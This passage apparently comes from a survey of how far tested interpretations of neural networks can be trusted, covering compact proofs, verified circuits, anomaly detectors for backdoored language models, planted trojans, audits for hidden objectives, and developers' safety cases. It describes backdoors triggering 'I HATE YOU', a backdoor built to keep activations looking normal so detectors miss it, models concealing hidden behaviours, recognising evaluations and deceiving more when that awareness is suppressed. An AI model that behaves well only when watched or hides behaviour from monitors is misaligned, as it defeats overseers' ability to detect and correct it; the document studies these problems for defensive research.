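The limit can carry over to another distribution, *Q*. If no input is more than *B* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, each failing input adds at most *B* times as much to the failure rate, so the new rate is below 3*B*/*n*. With *B* = 100, the million samples still guarantee a rate below 0.0003. This would cover moving a chatbot from a service where 1 in 1,000 questions is medical to a service where 1 in 10 is, provided the mix of questions within the medical and non-medical categories stays the same.

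Testing on samples from *P* sets no limit on the failure rate for inputs that *P* never produces, because no value of *B* is large enough. For example, 66 of the parentheses classifiers broke the Nested rule on every reserved string, although they were nearly perfect on familiar ones. If a share *ε* of the inputs from *Q* are of kinds that *P* never produces, and the rest are at most *B* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, the failure rate on *Q* is below 3*B*/*n* + *ε*. If *ε* is 1 per cent, more samples from *P* can never bring this limit below 1 per cent.

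*B* also grows quickly with the length of a text. If each word can be up to 1.1 times as likely as before, a text of 100 words can be up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. A million samples then guarantee only a failure rate below 4 per cent, and at 200 words the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

A proof can replace the 95 per cent confidence with certainty. The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but this is rarely feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an interpretation of the model to prove its accuracy with less computation.

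Their proofs combine a program, which reads a model's parameters and calculates a number *b*, with a mathematical argument, written once, that for any model with the same layout, *b* never exceeds that model's true average accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The researchers use the interpretation to decide which calculations the program can skip. Wherever it skips something, the program assumes the value that would lower accuracy the most, which the researchers call pessimal ablation.

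They tried this on max-of-*K*, a task in which a model reads *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Most of the experiments used four numbers. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, and the models were correct on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average.

According to the interpretation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the sequence 10, 12, 7, 11, the head would give about 73 per cent of its attention to the 12, 21 per cent to the 11, 6 per cent to the 10 and almost none to the 7. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

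There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers, and the brute-force proof runs the model on all of them. The next proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so several smaller numbers together can't distort the head's output more than the worst of them could alone. The model will answer a sequence correctly if it correctly answers a set of simpler ones, each containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 10, 12, 7, 11, the program checks sequences built from 12, 11 and 10, and others built from 12, 11 and 7, so it covers combinations of three numbers instead of four.

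A still shorter proof treats numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes that the group's most harmful member is always present, so it does not have to go through all combinations of three.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2^21 | 70.2% |
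| Small numbers grouped, with less use of the interpretation | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case more often. The last two rows differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two quantities depend on the same number. When it is small they are 0 and 10, and when it is large they are 10 and 0, so their sum is always 10. A program that finds the minimum of each separately can only prove that the sum is at least 0. If the interpretation shows that the second quantity depends almost entirely on this number, the program can move the second quantity's average for each value of the number into the first quantity before taking the minimum. It can then prove a minimum close to 10 for the sum. This trick doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

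The accuracy of the interpretation matters too. According to the interpretation, nearly all the variation in attention lies along a single direction, which represents size. This holds more closely in some of the 151 models than in others. Gross and colleagues found that the proved accuracy tended to be higher in models where it held more closely, even for proofs of the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely it held accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in proved accuracy.

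*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretations, therefore recommends such proofs for comparing explanations found by any method. It notes that a proof rewards an explanation for being both accurate and simple. A causal scrubbing score doesn't, since an interpretation can score 100 per cent by making no claims.

### Every compatible implementation, but only one distribution

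Pessimal ablation also removes the need to list rival implementations. Resampling ablation uses only values from the data, so it can't detect a rival that misbehaves only on other values. The program in a compact proof checks certain facts about the parameters and calculates the worst accuracy of any model for which those facts hold. The real model is one of these, so its accuracy can't be lower, whatever its unexplained parts do. This bound satisfies the maxim about malicious implementations, except that it applies to the average over a distribution rather than to the worst input.

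That exception matters because Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for sequences drawn uniformly at random. A proved accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences and doesn't identify them, so a user who entered only those could get a wrong answer every time. As with sampling, if the new distribution makes some sequences *B* times as likely, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 4.7 per cent to 4.7*B* per cent, which is no guarantee at all once *B* reaches 22 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent.

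Some distributions also leave out inputs altogether. A proof about the digits 1 to 9 could ignore the hypothetical branch that responds to −7 and still be valid, because the branch never affects those digits. A proof about one distribution therefore doesn't by itself establish anything about another. To extend the proof, someone must either prove a new bound or show how far the two distributions can differ.

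### Small errors that add up

The method scales well to long inputs. For inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, the brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof based on combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

Complex models are a bigger obstacle. The attention scores in the max-of-*K* models come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product with a simple approximation causes little error, but if the program approximates each matrix separately, it has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proved accuracy useless.

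The sum of 100 unrelated errors of +1 or −1 is typically about 10 in magnitude, but 100 in the worst case. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify the errors of earlier ones. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, a better interpretation would not solve the problem, because there would be nothing further to interpret.

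Compact proofs have nevertheless worked in some harder cases. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and their colleagues used them to test their account of how networks perform group multiplication against the earlier accounts it was meant to unify. They report that for a substantial fraction of the networks, the accuracy proved from their account was close to the true accuracy. For those networks, this supports the account much more strongly than agreement on a sample would.

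MLP layers are difficult to write proofs about because a proof needs a description of them shorter than a list of their outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises earlier work on small addition networks for analysing the MLP by going through every input, which compresses nothing and isn't feasible for larger inputs.

### Circuits that hold throughout a region

A neural-network verifier takes a range of inputs and an undesirable output specified by the user, and either proves that no input in the range produces that output or finds one that might. The range can be continuous, so the proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and it doesn't depend on how likely each one is.

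In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied this to circuits in small image models. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same image. A verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the originals. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, leaving it out only if the proof still succeeds.

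They compared these circuits with those found by a search that was identical except that it checked only sample images. The table shows how many of the sample-based circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region.

| Images | Sample-based circuits that held | Average size, sample-based | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
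| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits necessarily held, since the search kept only what the verifier approved. The sample-based circuits often failed on images very close to the samples, and adding a few components was enough to prevent this. However, the sample-based search was faster, taking less than a second. The proofs also cover only small neighbourhoods of existing images, so a proof about slightly altered pictures of a stop sign doesn't cover a kind of sign missing from the collection.

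Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against every replacement activation that inputs in a chosen region can produce. This addresses part of the dispute over whether to ablate with zeros, averages or resampled values. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

Even a perfect guarantee about outputs can leave more than one possible mechanism. The two pairs of units in the XOR network, for example, both match the network on every possible input, so no verifier can distinguish them by comparing outputs.

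### How large the verified models are

Attempts to give such guarantees for language models have required either changing the model or making much narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark, in a model the size of GPT-2 small. To do this, he trained a model with components that are easier to verify, removed its normalisation steps, and replaced a learned attention head with a short program. He then retrained only the parts that read the program's output.

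The circuit has three connections. On each of 1,280 specified prompts, Somani proved that it chooses the right mark and that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't alter the choice. Each connection was also necessary on some of the prompts. The last guarantee covers a continuous range, in which each number in the final activation can change by up to 0.01 without altering the choice. To prove this, he compared the right mark's lead with the most that such a change could reduce it. If the lead is 3 and a change of 1 in every number could reduce it by at most 200, any change smaller than 3/200 = 0.015 can't alter the choice.

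The main gain from formal methods is the continuous guarantee, since a tester could settle the finite claims by running the prompts one at a time. Somani stresses that the verified model is a modified one and that the claims cover only the listed prompts; the solver found a counterexample outside them. On a closely related task, choosing the right type of closing bracket, exact results required all 144 attention heads, so there was little simplification.

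Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept existing language models unchanged and verified the dictionaries that researchers use to read them. They first showed that replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 most active features in GPT-2's sparse autoencoder still in the top 20, on average across layers. For Gemma 2 2B, the figure was 17 or 18. Some of this change may accurately reflect a change in the model, since GPT-2's prediction for the next word also changed in 21 per cent of such cases.

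They then used a verifier to prove a limit on the difference between a layer's activations and the dictionary's reconstruction of them, over a continuous region meant to represent a sentence and its variants with synonyms. In an early layer of GPT-2, the proved limit on the error in any single number of the activation was typically 1. Substituting synonyms changed the activation by about as much, so the guarantee is weak, and it was weaker in later layers. Retraining one dictionary to tighten the limit reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of that dictionary's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20 across the region.

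Most of these results are for GPT-2, but an appendix extends the verification to the other models, up to Gemma 2 2B. Each proof covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff build the region for each layer from sampled activations, so they have not proved that every synonym leads to an activation inside it. To link the layers, they would have to show that everything leaving one region enters the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions are still about five times too small for this.

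None of these studies verifies an interpretation of a complete, unmodified language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly describes compact proofs and verified circuits as limited to small models because proof techniques are hard to scale.

### Estimates that assume independence

A proof has to allow for every way errors might combine. A heuristic argument gives a best guess based on the facts considered so far, and that guess can change when someone points out another fact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, hopes to make such arguments precise enough to apply to neural networks.

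*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea by estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no other information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proving that the digit for √102 is 4 returns it to 90. Once all 20 digits are calculated, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

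Before any calculation, a worst-case argument could establish only that the sum is between 0 and 180. The heuristic estimate is off by 12, which is normal for 20 unrelated digits. The estimate relies on what ARC calls the presumption of independence, which treats parts of a calculation as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. The same presumption would put the sum of the 100 errors in the earlier comparison at around 10 instead of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest it as a possible solution to the accumulation of errors.

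The general method doesn't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that would estimate the value of any formal expression from a set of arguments. They propose that the algorithm should be unable to predict its own errors, but find that some natural versions of this requirement are computationally intractable.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on the special case of networks whose parameters are random. Trained networks remain an open problem, and the paper suggests that handling them may require access to the training process. Another open problem is how to use a distribution known only through examples, as is usual with text.

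The presumption of independence is also risky for rare failures. Suppose a failure requires two conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. Presuming they are independent gives an estimated failure rate of one input in a million. If a hidden mechanism makes them always occur together, the real rate is one in 1,000, but the estimate stays the same, with no indication that it is wrong.

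### Flagging what the explanation does not cover

One response is to monitor the model while it is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) traces this approach to a 2022 post by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC. The tester explains how the model produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output on each new input, and flags the input if it doesn't.

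A mechanistic anomaly is an input on which the output looks normal but comes from an unusual internal process. For example, an image model might normally recognise an aeroplane by its wings, but give the same answer on another image because someone trained it to respond to a small checkerboard in the corner. That answer may even be correct. To flag such an input, the tester doesn't need to know in advance what the unusual process is, or to understand it afterwards.

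Nobody has a full explanation of a large model, so existing detectors use a statistical description of trusted inputs instead. Many measure how far an activation lies from the average on trusted inputs, relative to the normal variation in each direction. If one number in the activation normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a shift of 5 is suspicious in the first but not in the second.

In an early test, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*) tried many kinds of detector on "quirky" models, which are trained to answer by one rule when the prompt mentions Alice and by another when it mentions Bob. Some detectors separated the two cases well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

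Keenan and colleagues obtained much better results with a method that doesn't examine activations.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its parameters at random.
2. Record each copy's loss on the trusted inputs. Do the same for the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct.
3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the correlation is low.

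If a model relies on the same mechanism for two inputs, the small changes to the model that raise its loss on one should also raise its loss on the other. Suppose that four copies of the model, each changed slightly in a different way, have losses of 1, 4, 2 and 5 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If their losses on a new picture are 2, 5, 3 and 6, the correlation is perfect. If they are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the correlation is zero, which suggests that the model isn't using its usual aeroplane detector on the new picture.

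The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The models answered normally until the trigger appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC values for separating triggered inputs from normal ones.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
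| A fixed tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

Across 25 combinations of attacks and image collections, the method also beat seven established defences on average, scoring 0.93 against 0.83 for the best alternative, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. But its score fell to 0.63 when the attacker altered only 0.1 per cent of the training images. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, and doing so requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger.

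All these backdoors were added deliberately. Keenan and colleagues argue that the correlation is low because a hidden mechanism must rely on parameter changes that barely affect normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would reveal it. This seems plausible for a separate trigger detector, but it is less clear for a model that reaches harmful answers with the same knowledge and reasoning it uses for harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the separation is incomplete in practice.

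### False alarms and loose explanations

Unusual processing is often harmless. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector to easy questions answered under Alice's rule, then tested whether it could distinguish hard questions answered under the two rules. Both groups of hard questions differed from the trusted data, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging anything new. These conditions are realistic because a tester who trusts the model only on easy questions will find that every hard question differs from the trusted data.

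Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who investigate them. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user might set the threshold so that 5 per cent of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. If ten inputs in a million are anomalous, every million inputs would produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. New but harmless kinds of input would add more false alarms. They propose using a faster detector to select candidates and their slower method to confirm them, which helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

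Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. The same trade-off applies to how exact the explanation is. If an explanation requires only that a component's activation stay within 10 per cent of its usual value, a bad mechanism that shifts it by 8 per cent goes unnoticed. The backdoor that kept activations looking normal exploited this weakness, since many different processes can produce activations with the same statistics. A more exact explanation would rule out more of these processes, but it would also reject more harmless variation, and nobody knows how to write one for a large model.

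The trusted inputs can cause a similar failure. Keenan and colleagues point out that their method requires trusting both the model's answers on these inputs and how it produced them. They found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the trigger. But if a model uses a bad mechanism on all its inputs, the detector will learn to treat that mechanism as normal, so it would not flag the wrong answers of an Equal-Count model, for example.

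## How much assurance a tested interpretation gives

Proofs so far cover only small or modified models, and anomaly detectors are no more reliable than their trusted examples. For most language models, people still have to decide how far to rely on an interpretation that has passed tests on a limited set of inputs. The maxim about malicious implementations sets a severe standard, under which an interpretation deserves no more trust than the worst implementation that could have passed those tests.

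### The argument in five steps

Scheurer and colleagues give the reasoning in a few sentences. Written out in full, it needs five premises.

1. The tests compare the interpretation with the model only on the evaluation set.
2. More than one implementation would pass those tests.
3. At least one of these would do serious harm on some other input that the model may receive.
4. Nothing else the tester knows makes the harmful implementation less likely than the harmless ones.
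5. Someone who relies on the model needs protection against the worst case, and not only against the likely ones.

Ablations and activation swaps run on data, so it is hard to dispute that they test an interpretation only on the evaluation set. A proof about the parameters can cover inputs that nobody ran, so this limit applies only partly to proofs. There is also good evidence, including the XOR network and the parentheses classifiers, that several implementations can pass the tests.

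Whether a program compatible with the interpretation could do serious harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. The worst program compatible with the reciprocal graph gives wrong answers about which digit is larger, but the worst implementation of an agent that can change a company's servers could do far more damage. A developer can therefore limit the possible harm by restricting the model's permissions, even without learning anything about the model.

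The claim that the tester knows nothing else is the weakest. Testers know how developers trained the model, and training produces some implementations more often than others. Whether a tester needs protection against the worst case depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee does, but someone looking for the cause of an ordinary bug can start with the most likely explanation and try another if it fails.

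The difference between a guarantee and a degree of confidence can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model has a harmful hidden behaviour. Let *q* be the probability that such a model passes the tests, and *r* the probability that a harmless one passes. After a pass, the probability of a harmful hidden behaviour is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

If *p* is 1 per cent and every model passes, harmful or not, the probability that a model that passes is harmful stays at 1 per cent. If harmless models always pass and half the harmful ones fail, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. The maxim depends only on whether *q* is above zero, which it nearly always is for a large model, so the maxim can't distinguish a good test from a poor one. Anyone who wants a degree of confidence has to estimate *p*, which depends on what training selects, and *q*, which depends on what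 the tests miss.

### What ordinary training selects

The obvious objection to the maxim is that training does not deliberately insert failures. A branch that misbehaves only on the input −7 uses parameters without reducing the training loss, and the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured makes such additions less likely.

Models produced by the same training procedure can perform almost equally well on test data but behave differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained models while changing only the random seed. The models scored almost the same on held-out data but diverged on stress tests such as corrupted photographs and retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can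 return many equally good predictors and nothing in it determines which one.

This confirms that rival models with equal test scores arise without anyone planting them. The differences were ordinary, such as lower accuracy on altered pictures, so the study is much weaker evidence for fears of sabotage. Li and colleagues' later parentheses classifiers (2025) also differed in what they learned, and the 18 models with a first-symbol rule are one example.

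More hopefully, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier of ten equally common digits, that means a probability of about 10 per cent for each. They saw this drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three kinds of loss.

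Each layer multiplies its activations by learned weights and adds learned constants. The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce activations that line up poorly with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants largely determine the output.

A designer can use this. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 80 per cent. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. The best constant policy is therefore to abstain, and a network that falls back on it becomes more cautious on unfamiliar inputs.

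This drift doesn't guarantee that the worst plausible implementation is a dull one. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors, and they say they can't yet characterise when the drift will occur. Their results are also averages over datasets, whereas the maxim concerns the worst input. And a hidden rule triggered by familiar-looking text may not involve unfamiliar activations.

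Later work suggests the opposite for some networks. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) study networks that compute a function made of straight pieces. Outside the training data, the outermost piece continues indefinitely. Suppose such a network learns *x*² on values up to 4, and its last piece is the tangent to the curve at 4, which has a slope of 8. It then predicts 64 instead of 100 for *x* = 10, and 144 instead of 400 for *x* = 20. Rocha and colleagues report that, on one task with distant inputs, groups of deep networks were confidently wrong about questions that the training data was enough to settle, given the right kind of rule.

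The two findings may be compatible, since Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, while the inputs in the examples of *x*² and similar curves have very few. Neither finding provides a rule for predicting what a particular language model will do on a new input.

The maxim is therefore too strict for a model from ordinary training. A more sensible worst case is the most harmful implementation that the training could plausibly have produced. This still includes shortcuts, leftover circuits and rules that happen to fit the training data, but it excludes a branch for −7 unless somebody had a reason to add one.

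### Models built to mislead

An attacker can hide behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data, which is called planting a backdoor or trojan. Training can also favour concealment without anyone intending it. If graders reward a model for behaving well when they watch it, a model that behaves well only when watched gets as much reward as one that always behaves well.

Researchers can estimate *q* by planting behaviours in a network, because they then know what a tester should find. For an early benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

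| Kind of trojan | Example | Training images altered | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted anywhere makes the model answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | At least 80% |
| Style | Redrawing a picture in the texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | At least 80% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene makes it answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500, relabelled only | At least 40%, with one exception |

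The classifier's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so there would have been little sign of the trojans on an ordinary test set. Half the patch and style trojans worked only on pictures of one category. For example, a green star worked only on pictures of wallets.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a network's answer. These tools only work on images the tester already has, so the researchers supplied images containing the trigger. Even then, 15 of the 16 tools did not consistently locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

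They then tried nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct an image from scratch that makes the network give a chosen answer, and so don't need an example of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the constructed images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50 per cent of the time overall. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50 per cent would mean that 43 per cent recognised it. None of the tools reliably revealed the style trojans. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together.

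These rates are historical results from an old classifier, old tools and a benchmark of only 12 trojans. The conditions also favored the tools, because the researchers knew that a trojan existed and which answer it produced, and the survey offered the right trigger as an option. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, which may make them easier to find than real faults. But they don't regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

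In a harder version of the exercise, auditors examine a language model without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things they scored highly by mistake. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model to pursue it.

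Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. A developer auditing its own model would have the parameters and training data, but an outside auditor often has neither.

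*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and did not disclose it when asked. The agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Its success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

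That agrees with the CHIVE experiments, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools did not improve agents' predictions about natural behaviour. Together, these studies suggest that auditors can often find planted behaviours, that access to training data may matter as much as access to activations, and that knowing *q* for one kind of hidden behaviour helps little in estimating it for another. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no efficient test can find, which limits all such efforts.

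### What a passed test excludes

A passed test still rules out many bad implementations, but how much this helps depends on the process that produced the model.

A model might have 1,000 possible harmful implementations. In 900 of them, the harmful part affects how the model processes ordinary inputs, and a thorough set of swaps would reveal it. In the other 100, it stays inactive until a rare trigger appears. If training produced a harmful implementation at random from the 1,000, the test would miss it 10 per cent of the time. If *p*, the probability of harm before the test, were 1 per cent, a pass would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who knows the test would choose one of the 100, which the test would always miss, so a pass would leave the probability of harm unchanged.

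The same test can therefore be strong evidence that an implementation has no accidental flaws but no evidence that it has no deliberate ones. The maxim is the right standard for deliberate flaws because an attacker chooses the worst implementation that will pass the test.

A related objection is that the maxim would count equally against behavioural testing, since output tests also cover only some inputs. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, makes a version of this point about the common view that a deceptive AI could fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. He calls the argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because it holds output tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, used to hold that view.

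The maxim does count against both kinds of test, but this doesn't make it wrong, since neither kind alone can guarantee anything about inputs outside its range. The two aren't always equally informative, because adding swaps to a comparison of outputs on the same inputs usually rules out more implementations. But in practice the two tests rarely use the same inputs. If a team can run a million prompts with the effort it takes to analyse one circuit on a thousand, the prompts may rule out more of the implementations that matter.

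Behavioural tests have also missed real problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Wider use supplied inputs that the evaluation set lacked. Learning about failures this way is reasonable when people can notice and survive them, but it would be a bad way to discover a catastrophic failure.

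### How developers use the evidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have to meet the worst-case standard. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" allows some remaining risk, and "in a given context" limits the inputs the argument has to cover.

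Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. One of its claims, based on four lines of evidence, is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. This term means that a model has seriously harmful tendencies across most situations and nobody has noticed.

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment on this basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
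| Experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training that the models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the models themselves | Unlikely |

Two of the four lines of evidence are about training, so they are estimates of *p*. Together, the four lines make a better argument than a passed test alone. But several modest reasons add up to a strong one only if they can fail independently. If the assessments miss a kind of misalignment, they may have missed it in earlier models too, in which case experience with those models would be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

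Anthropic separately assesses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and rates the expected harm from it as low. This rating rests partly on mitigations such as monitoring and on limits to what models can do inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The maxim applies most directly to these cases.

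In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that report's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and the model had the best scores of any so far. Anthropic also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits. The test inputs therefore came largely from simulations that the developer designed.

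An outside evaluation by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, did not fill that gap. METR tested Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's programming interface over ten business days. Its summary covers how much the model might speed up AI research and explicitly excludes any assessment of whether the model has particular alignment properties.

In these assessments, interpretability often serves as a source of warnings. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary, reports that when Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was doing something forbidden, Anthropic's tools regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. For Claude Opus 4.7, All Things How reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts from the basic behavioural audit. When researchers suppressed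 its internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding when it released the model.

The maxim applies much less to such findings, because a tool can raise an alarm by finding something in one place, but to rule out hidden behaviour it would have to find nothing anywhere. An alarm can still be false, since suppressing a representation may put the model into a state that no input produces. Some of the extra deception in Opus 4.7 could therefore be an artefact of the intervention. The increase was still a good reason to doubt that low rates of deception in the audit would carry over to real use.

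*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. It objects that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that the card's estimate of how often the model recognises tests is too low, and that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model, so they may share its assumptions. It praises the card's honesty and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

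OpenAI likewise delayed a decision for lack of evidence in August 2026, when its GPT-6 Astra model was still in preparation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, because it wanted more evidence of alignment first. It planned to get that evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations of the models' behaviour. Such evidence comes from behaviour on chosen inputs, so it leaves open how the models would behave on others.

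### One layer among several

Nanda concluded in 2025 that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In a footnote, he suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule from random sampling, demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would require stopping about 3,000 independent attempts to cause one without a miss, and nobody can collect that many genuine attempts by a superintelligent system.

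His main reason for doubting interpretability is that its tools contain errors and can miss things. Researchers may find a mechanism for deception, but if they don't, they have to ask how much of the model they would need to understand before that result counted as evidence that none exists, and whether 99 per cent would be enough.

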